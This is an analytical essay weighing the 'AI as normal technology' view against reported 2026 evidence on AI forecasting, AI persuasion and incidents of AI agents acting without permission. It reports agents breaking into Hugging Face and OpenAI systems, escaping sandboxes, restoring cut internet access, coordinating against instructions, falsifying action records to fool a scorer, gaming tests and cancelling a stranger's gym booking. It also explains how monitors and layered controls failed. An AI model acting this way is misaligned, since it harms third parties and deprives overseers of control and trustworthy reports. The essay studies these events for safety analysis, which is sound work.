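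People aided by AI can match other AI only if their own AI is trustworthy. Alexander and his *AI 2027* co-authors raise this objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, asking who would defend people if the defender's AI were also misaligned. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that a misaligned system could sway the people who audit it. They also found that the share of a chat partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up, which is some evidence that people are poor at noticing when a chat partner misleads them.

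Those people were chatting about politics with a stranger and had no particular reason to check. An auditor can compare the system's account with logs, or ask a model from another developer. But Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in the joint statement in Asterisk that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, so the two of them can't assume that the AI helping people keep up is aligned.

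### What no forecaster can know

The two predictions rest on what Narayanan and Kapoor call *irreducible error*, the error that remains because events are partly random. Where this error is large and people already perform close to the limit it sets, a more capable AI can do almost no better than they do.

Forecasters often measure accuracy by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose that the best possible use of all available information would put the chance of flour getting dearer next month at 70%. A forecaster who gives it a probability of q will score, on average,

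(q − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3

The second part, 0.21, is the irreducible error, which even a perfect forecaster would have. A person who says 60% averages 0.22 and an AI that says 70% averages 0.21, a difference so small that it would take a great many questions to detect.

Heninger and Johnson give a physical reason for such limits. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess from the local climate record. Better instruments help little. If an error doubled every day, measuring ten times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about three days. Heninger and Johnson suspect that some human behaviour is unpredictable for the same reason, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people over long periods. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how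 chaotic the brain as a whole is.

Several readers replied that control does not depend on predicting far ahead. A good pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers without calculating where it will go after ten bounces. Likewise, an agent with copies of itself in 50 places does not need to predict which ones defenders will delete. This seems to me the better argument when a single-minded agent acts in an indifferent world, but another reader noticed that it leaves out other people who are also trying to control the outcome. If they can check and correct more often than the agent can, they may undo its work with much less intelligence than it has.

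In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander reports Daniel Reeves's view that people are already near the limit. Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, did only 3% to 6% better than simple statistical models at forecasting sports results and box office takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep their games unpredictable. The markets in the sports data improved on a blind 50% guess by 0.04 Brier points, while professional forecasters on the site Metaculus improve on it by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions. He puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best humans at about 70%, but says nobody can estimate the ceiling convincingly.

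### Bots against professional forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They set no deadline. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

Metaculus runs the most direct test. Between January and April 2026, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well. The bots averaged −1.25 points a question, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals won by a margin that chance could easily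 explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won again in the summer, by 0.26 points, which is even harder to distinguish from a draw. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

The bots had their best-known success in another competition, the seasonal Metaculus Cup. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Bots came first, second and fifth, and the best human came third. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot. In the spring Cup, the highest-placed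 bot that Telling the Future mentions came third.

Hindustan Times reports the finishing order but not the winning margin, and notes that the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The Cup also ranks entrants separately, so it does not show that a bot can beat a trained team. In the contest that did include a trained team, the team stayed narrowly ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly concludes only that AI has probably drawn level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

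The forecasting prediction has held, though by much less than its authors might have expected. Another year like the last would probably prove it wrong, unless AI and human forecasters are approaching the same limit. The word "meaningfully" also leaves open how large a lead would count.

The standard questions leave out conditional forecasts, which matter more for gaining power. These estimate what will happen if somebody does something, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts thought they were still behind the top superforecasters. For an agent considering a break-in, predicting how the security team would respond is much more useful than predicting the next election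 result.

Forecasting can also bring in money, which an escaped system would need. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary bot could earn. A person also owned the account. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had made 6% on $100,000 since June. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a founder of Preseen who expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon. If so, an escaped system would be betting mostly against other machines.

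### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Hackenburg and colleagues have since run the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and the debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and got paid time to research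 them. The table shows the average shift in opinion, in points, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

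The AI's lead came from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims shifted opinions further, and the number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate ones. When the researchers asked again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

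People give up nothing when they change their minds about a policy, so these three experiments don't test the prediction. The fourth comes closer to doing so. After a chat with either an AI or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

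It is doubtful that people who were persuaded to give away the extra pence acted against their own interest. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discounted a similar earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. One could object that the extra pence were a real loss, since the control group shows that people would otherwise have kept them. But a person who learns what a pound can do for a child and then gives it away may be doing exactly what she wants. Hackenburg and colleagues call the behaviour consequential but low-stakes. A proper test would have to persuade people to do something they would regret if they understood it, such as giving away a bank password, and it is hard to see how researchers could run that with real losses.

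The prediction therefore remains untested, but Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for it is now weaker. They had written that human performance at persuasion is close to the limit, but this is not true of text conversations about policy, where the AI moved opinions about 50% further than elite debaters did. They might reply that the AI was only more patient, since they had left open how much allowance to make for people's limited patience. That reply would make the result consistent with their wording, but it would not help people outside an experiment, where nobody limits the AI to human speed.

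There are better reasons to doubt that the result carries over to taking power. The participants in the experiments had volunteered and were paid to read long messages. They were talking to strangers, whereas an employee may give more weight to a colleague she has known for years. A system also has to get past message filters and identity checks to reach its target.

### What the predictions can show about seizure

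An agent that needs human help only has to persuade the people most willing to give it. If one employee in 1,000 would give it a password, it could approach 5,000 and expect five to agree. Fraudsters already work this way, and a more persuasive machine would make it easier. But any of the other 4,995 might report the approach, and a rule that two people must approve a payment still works when one of them has been deceived.

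If both predictions fail, and by 2028 AI beats the best human teams at forecasting and can talk people into harming themselves, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose their claim that people are near the limit at these tasks. People could still match AI at forecasting by using its forecasts, but they would depend on it as much as a chess player depends on a program. An AI system could seize power more easily in some ways, because it could recruit allies and plan further ahead. But the failed predictions would not show that any system had a motive to seize power, or that defenders could not remove it.

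If both predictions hold, people are safer from an AI system that has to outguess or persuade a society, but not much safer from one that breaks into computers. Irreducible error is large in elections because millions of people and accidents decide them. It is much smaller in software, where a flaw that lets an intruder in today will usually still work tomorrow.

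## What AI agents have done without permission

If breaking into computers is the easiest part of seizing power for an AI system, evidence of break-ins should appear before evidence of anything worse. That happened in 2026, when agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers, mostly while the companies were still training or testing them. Some agents did what their testers had asked, some misused access they already had, and several hundred took part in breaking into a company that nobody had told them to attack.

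### Attacks in government tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has models attack a simulated computer network in a sequence of 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a later version finished 6 of 10. These results show that models can now finish a long simulated attack, but ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was better, since two equally good versions would differ by this much roughly a quarter of the time. If every step were equally hard, a model would need to get about 96% of steps right to finish 3 attempts in 10 and about 98% to finish 6 in 10, so a small gain per step makes a large difference over a long task.

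Both versions had permission, because AISI had asked for the attack. The results are evidence of what the models can do, but not of whether a model would attack anyone without being asked.

In September 2026, AISI reported a test of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run in a full simulation without the cyber classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous hacking. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, tampering with software that other people would install in order to attack targets outside its task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs. The attacks harmed nobody because the targets were simulated, but on real computers they would have been unauthorised access.

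The percentages count completed attacks, so part of the rise may reflect Astra's greater skill rather than a greater readiness to attack. They also seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra was better aligned than Sol in simulated coding work. Both results can be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming and worse in a simulated attack with its filters off.

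In July 2026, agents also took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of AISI's 122 test runs. MINT Research's *AI Security and Frontier Hazards* (2026) reports that AISI attributed 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that the model chose to try to manipulate software developers. The incident was at least out-of-scope use.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, responded by separating three defences: the closed test environment (or *sandbox*), live monitoring, and the behaviour a model has learned in training. He expects better engineering to reduce such incidents. But Anthropic tells Claude in its published principles to avoid deceptive actions, and Wolf asks whether a model trained to be honest stays honest when it is concentrating on a hacking goal. The incident also makes it harder to blame such failures entirely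 on companies rushing, because AISI is a public body whose job is to test models safely.

### Notes on a shared server

OpenAI's agents began to misuse their access in May 2026, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in training that had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to get online through the internal server from which agents install software, but failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the same server asking other agents to upload it.

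OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for this server so that they could install software. They used it to leave notes, which was out-of-scope use rather than unauthorised access because they did not need to break into anything. There were two cases of unauthorised access after that. Later in May, agents got past their restrictions and reached the internet, and on 26 June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of the server. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the server, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the notes.

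Of the first two agents, one was completing a spreadsheet and the other needed a database of proteins. Neither had a hacking task, so the whole affair can't be explained by OpenAI telling its agents to hack and the agents going too far.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI resumed in July, a model has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research examining what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a new message board that one of them had set up and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files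 there. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code between 10 and 13 July on 41 of the workers that handle datasets in Hugging Face's live service. They gained full control of at least one machine and administrator-level control of a cluster of machines, obtained credentials for internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

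*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets, which appeared to relate to tests like the one they were taking. Hugging Face found that no altered software had gone out to its users, but Dubach notes that this does not show the agents lacked the access to alter it.

The agents also got into a third company's customer account and then turned back to OpenAI. From 13 to 19 July they worked their way into its internal network and gained full administrator control of a research cluster that supported the virtual machines OpenAI used for its experiments. Of these cases, this one came closest to giving agents lasting power, because an agent that controls the computers on which agents run might be able to keep itself running.

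The agents did not copy themselves to computers their developer does not control. Headlines such as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* use "escape" for getting out of a test environment, which is much easier. The 16-event timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes no copying of a model's weights, and the agents lasted only as long as OpenAI's test runs. METR also found that a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. These included every agent it had identified as a central coordinator, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

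However, agents re-established both the message board and their internet access, by different routes, within days of OpenAI's repairs in early July. The model that drove the attack had been in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI says that training reinforced some of its rule-breaking, which may have made it more likely to use similar methods in the test. Wiping a server deletes the notes on it but doesn't change the model's weights, so a habit learned in training remains. Still, the agents were running again only because OpenAI had resumed the tests.

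### What the agents were trying to do

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, METR gave a different account of the motive. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had found each flag in the intended way. METR found that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

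The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so hundreds of agents broke into another company without improving their scores. Many of them were working on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

METR read the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts and concluded that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and tended to help their "peers". This reasoning contradicts Fortune's suggestion that the AI did not know it was hacking. Of 533 agents active on the board at the time, more than 90% quickly joined in, some perhaps only briefly. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because the attack was unauthorised.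 Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, finds some comfort in the motive. He writes in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the system was trying to cheat on a test and had not set itself any high-level goal. He is right about the ultimate aim, but the agents' intermediate aims matter too. In July, the agents gained administrator control of other people's computers while trying to pass the test. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access, credentials and information because these would be useful to the group. Carlsmith predicted this pattern when he argued that power helps with almost any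 objective.

At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% falsified small parts of it. In every case METR saw, the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, and they made no comparable effort to hide their written reasoning. But METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

METR's findings are limited because OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions with METR and could remove confidential material. There was also so much to read that METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Its report is still the most detailed outside account of any of these incidents, and METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly notes it.

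### Other agents, other organisations

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports that Anthropic found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the tests had been running with faulty settings since as early as April. Mythos 5 produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

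More OpenAI cases came to light in September. Sydney Von Arx and others discovered OpenAI agents communicating through public wikis, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. enikos.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, a Greek summary of a New York Times article, reports that the agents had been using an abandoned German-language programming wiki since May. Their tasks were to look up information such as population and economic figures, but they were soon discussing how to see test questions in advance. Anyone can usually write on a wiki, so this looks like out-of-scope use, even though OpenAI had restricted such communication.

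The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more instances of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer, though probing a site does not mean gaining access to it.

Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells tools for governing AI, describes a small case from ordinary use. An Australian man asked an agent to book him a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list, so he asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other members' places, cancelled the booking of the person at the top of the list, and moved its user up. It could not undo the cancellation. The man had let the agent use his own booking, but nobody had given it authority over anyone else's, so this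 counts as unauthorised access.

The gym case is an anecdote from a company with something to sell, but it shows a situation that Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the robot that steals paperclips doesn't cover. The robot's owner switches it off at once because the theft gets the owner into trouble. In the gym case, the agent disadvantaged a stranger and got its user a better place in the queue. Such a user may have little reason to complain about the agent, or may not know what it did.

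The table sorts the main cases by how far the agents went.

| Case | Setting | Furthest degree |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 32-step network attack | Simulation in which testers asked for the attack | Permitted use |
| AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra | Simulation without cyber classifiers | Unauthorised access, but only simulated |
| AISI's 122 runs | Testing, with actions on the internet | At least out-of-scope use |
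| Notes on OpenAI's software server | Training | Out-of-scope use |
| OpenAI agents on public wikis | Testing | Out-of-scope use |
| Hugging Face | Testing with reduced safeguards | Unauthorised access |
| OpenAI's research cluster | Testing with reduced safeguards | Unauthorised access |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Testing with faulty settings | Unauthorised access |
| The gym booking | Ordinary use | Unauthorised access |

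### Development or deployment

Most of these cases happened before anyone had deployed the agent for the task in question, which is a problem for a central claim of the normal technology view. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed, not when it is developed. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* repeats this as advice and gives Anthropic's Mythos as an example. It says Anthropic had shown Mythos's dangers only in controlled experiments, and nobody had observed them in real-world deployment.

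That is sensible advice for a manager deciding what to buy, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, whose main attacker was a model that was not for sale. Fowler compares the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. A virus can make people ill without anyone deciding to use it, and he concludes that AI companies' controls are not good enough.

Broadening "deployment" to include any connection of an AI system to real computers could save the claim, but the claim would then no longer be a reason to find slow diffusion reassuring. Under that definition, OpenAI deployed its agents when it gave them tools and a server, and developers deploy a new model as soon as they start training it to use real computers.

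Testing may even be more dangerous than release. OpenAI runs a model without the filters its customers get when it wants to find out the most the model can do. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI was measuring its own safeguards after the event, but it is plausible that they lower the rate. The danger of testing is also a problem for the idea of a trial period, because Narayanan and Kapoor rely on developers to test for deception and other faults before release, and a system can do harm during those tests. Fowler quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who calls tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks "a spectacularly risky business".

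The pattern may partly reflect where people have looked. OpenAI and Anthropic keep detailed records of their own tests and searched them after July. Nobody keeps such records of all everyday use, such as booking a gym class, so minor cases there are probably more common than the table shows.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accept the main criticism, that their original essay paid too little attention to safety risks that arise during development and evaluation rather than widespread deployment. This doesn't affect their economic argument, but it means that slow adoption can no longer serve as a general answer to questions about safety.

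### What people had supplied

In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, says the AI "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". He calls it the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations. He is right that the AI directed the attack, since no person planned it or chose Hugging Face as a target.

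OpenAI, though, had supplied the agents with computers, tools for writing and running programs, and a server that could itself reach the internet. It gave them a hacking task, removed their filters and let them reason for an extraordinarily long time. It had also trained models to work together in groups, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a spillover from that training. Other people contributed by accident. Hugging Face users had left working credentials on the public internet, and several companies' software had flaws. Dubach therefore describes the attacker as a system made up of a model, its tools, permissions and network connections, and the time it had.

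OpenAI did not grant the agents everything they used. They restored internet access that OpenAI had cut off, and they found each other although OpenAI wanted them to work separately. They combined previously unknown flaws to escape a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated. The agents used the little access people gave them to take more, which is the mixture of granted authority and seizure that Carlsmith worried about, except that no customer had hired them.

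This incident is good evidence for the part of the objection that says AI could gain access nobody gave it. It is much weaker evidence that a system could support itself, because running AI on this scale is expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of AI processing just to analyse the agents' messages and transcripts. The agents did take over one outside computing environment, which a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and METR describes them using it to reach the internet more easily. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that they accessed other third-party environments. These environments gave the agents some outside computing power, but far less than OpenAI was paying for to run tens of thousands of agents.

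### Rival readings of the incidents

Some commentators think the reaction has been overblown. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that "cheating" and "hacking" are the wrong words, because OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and they followed a logical path to an outside server. Sinha thinks that talk of rogue minds misdirects public concern. Lawfare borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term *criti-hype*, which means criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise it. It accuses OpenAI of turning a crisis to its advantage, but not of staging the breach.

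Higgins is right that the restrictions were inadequate, as OpenAI admits. But a break-in is still hacking if the restrictions were poor, and agents wrote in their own reasoning that the attack was unethical. The charge of hype is also weaker than usual here, because Hugging Face discovered the break-in and announced it before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the incidents more seriously than the sceptics do. In their account, people in AI safety mostly see a crisis for alignment and expect it to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly, while cybersecurity professionals mostly see companies that neglected basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the security professionals about the cause, and say that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike those professionals, they say that control of AI agents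 is not a solved problem, and that it will keep pace with more capable agents only if people invest in it. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they call for more research on control, tools that apply existing research, and standards for how companies govern themselves.

This position is more cautious than the one they held a year earlier. They wrote in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions, and in their guide that control without alignment did not seem particularly hard. They now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This weakens the premise that markets and regulators punish poor control, since OpenAI and Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to avoid breaking into other firms. They also say they underplayed *jaggedness*, the tendency of AI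 to be far better at some tasks than others, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

They also claim some support from the events, because they had expected dangerous behaviour to show itself gradually, and the "rogue" agents became notorious while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. I find the limited harm less reassuring than they do. The harm to Hugging Face was limited largely because the agents were looking for clues about a scorer, and people hoping to sabotage the company could have done much more with administrator control. The agents' failure to cover their tracks is also weak evidence, because they were mostly trying to fool a scoring program and seldom seem to have tried to hide from people.

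The safety camp objected to relying on control long before the incidents. The AI Futures Project's reply to the original essay disputed six theses, including the claim that control is sufficient without alignment. The agents' reasoning is new evidence for this objection, since they understood that they were out of bounds and carried on. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander objects to people who dismiss worrying possibilities as "magic". He remembers sceptics saying that AI would need someone to "magically" find billions of dollars' worth of computing, which companies then found by ordinary means. His example is a good reason not to treat the missing steps to lasting power as impossible, but it gives no reason to expect them soon.

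The incident doesn't show whether alignment or control matters more, because both failed. Agents with better judgement would have given up on the impossible task, and a better sandbox would have contained the agents despite their poor judgement. In response, OpenAI is training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unknown agents, and it is building stricter isolation between its experiments and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that a company's next pound would do more good if spent on control. That is plausible while companies leave known controls unused, but it will be harder to defend once they have adopted them.

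The two camps agree more about the historical comparison. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that the graduate student Robert Morris released to measure the size of the early internet. A bug caused it to overwhelm some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. The damage shocked institutions into preparing for deliberate attacks, and the essay argues that people should expect and even welcome accidents like the one at Hugging Face for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the worm is a good analogy for what may be about to happen. The worm went further than OpenAI's agents in one respect, because it copied itself from machine to machine and Morris could not call it back. But it could use only the methods he had written into it, while the agents kept finding new ones, so a repair that stops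 one of their attacks gives less protection against the next.

Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, is more worried about malicious people deliberately deploying swarms of agents that are better equipped than OpenAI's accidental one. Narayanan and Kapoor share this concern, and write that neither alignment nor control helps against malicious users, so other defences are needed. They think it plausible that more capable agents will shift the balance towards attackers, but add that most cybercriminals use simple methods and find it harder to make money from a break-in than to break in. An AI system trying to turn stolen access into lasting power would face the same difficulty.

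Narayanan and Kapoor say the public has reacted fiercely to these comparatively small harms. They call it "an open question" whether this reaction will lead to meaningful changes in how companies behave, and they treat the answer as a test of how useful their framework is.

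## Whether unauthorised access would be noticed and reversed

People who fear that AI could seize power also have to show that defenders would act too late. An agent that breaks into a computer needs time to spread, earn money and establish itself on machines that its developer does not control, and defenders need time to notice and remove it. Defenders who need a week will stop an agent that needs three months, but even a good security team may be too slow to stop one that needs only a day.

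Narayanan and Kapoor expect the defenders to win because of downstream defences, AI that finds weaknesses before attackers do, developers' ability to examine the inside of a model, and *defence in depth*, which means that an intruder has to get past several protections. The incidents of 2026 tested all four.

### The four defences in practice

The Hugging Face break-in is the strongest evidence for downstream defences. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, five days after agents first ran commands on its machines, without help from OpenAI, the agents' developer. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had taken OpenAI's data. When OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in its own investigation three days later, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

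CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, warned in October that AI agents had reached confidential data at Indian organisations during testing (The Hacker News, *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing*, 2026). Nobody detected the agents at the time, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns* (2026). In Australia, an OpenAI agent got past the controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public, but it does not seem to have reached any patient records (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files*, 2026).

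ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* goes further and claims that monitoring and controls were lacking in every documented case. This is too sweeping, since Hugging Face was able to reconstruct about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from its logs. But in the same article Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, raises the fair question of whether a company would notice if a developer gave a coding agent a long task, walked away, and the agent started hacking somebody. Many companies would not. Downstream defences therefore depend on the organisation that runs them, and an agent looking for somewhere to hide can choose the organisation with the weakest defences.

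The case for AI as a defender is that attackers and defenders need the same skill to find flaws. OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the software on OpenAI's internal server. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, has since repaired them. Its chief technology officer, Yoav Landman, told The Hacker News (*OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach*, 2026) that the same capability will let defenders find such flaws first. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if developers trained models to refuse this work, defenders would lose a good tool, while determined attackers could train their own models.

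Landman's argument covers finding flaws, but defenders also have to repair them, and then everyone who uses the software has to install the repair. On 19 July, agents took control of a machine at OpenAI through a recent, already public flaw in the Linux operating system, even though OpenAI had some of the world's best models for finding such flaws. AI will probably speed up finding flaws more than installing repairs, and attackers can read about a flaw before the repair is installed.

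Agents also often got in with working passwords and access tokens that people had left in public places. On 10 July they found 14 valid Hugging Face tokens in a single public dataset. Defenders could have run the same search more easily and without breaking any rules, so this part of the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor. The organisations did not routinely check for exposed credentials, a habit that AI could make much easier to keep up.

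Looking inside a model worked well for OpenAI, but only after the attack. It reviewed the written reasoning from millions of training and test runs and found that cheating and probing of the surrounding computers had increased during the training of the model that drove the attack. OpenAI could have read this reasoning earlier, but its monitoring had concentrated on its own staff's use of coding agents and given less attention to research runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own estimate, made when it already knew what to look for.

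Hugging Face had the intruder's actions in its logs, but it could not inspect the model or its reasoning, which were at OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor count inspection among the defender's advantages, but the defender is often not the developer. In July, OpenAI did not know that it had anything to inspect.

Defence in depth uses several protections, so that an attempt must get past all of them to succeed. If a test environment has three protections that fail independently, and each stops nine attempts out of ten, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. That would be excellent protection against a single agent, but if 10,000 agents each tried once, about ten would get through. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. They also told one another what worked, so one success could help hundreds of others.

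The protections also depended on one another. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could all reach the software server, which was connected, so they could get online once they controlled it. OpenAI drew the usual lesson that controls must overlap without depending on one another, and added that companies should expect models to attack the controls themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend overlapping, independent controls. The events count against the way OpenAI applied this principle, and they raise the standard for everyone else.

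### How long it took to notice

The table compares when agents acted with when people found out. The dates for OpenAI's own systems and for Hugging Face come mostly from OpenAI's logs. The Medicare dates are less certain. The agent reportedly entered the portal on 18 June, and OpenAI reportedly learned of it in August.

| Case | Act | Noticed | Disclosed | Response | Act to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
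| Agents' files on OpenAI's software server | From 20 April | 5 July | 26 August | Server rebuilt 6 July | 76 days |
| Administrator control of that server | 26 June | 5 July | 26 August | Server rebuilt 6 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face), 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July | Tests stopped 20 July, models shut down by 29 July | 5 days at most, 9 days for OpenAI |
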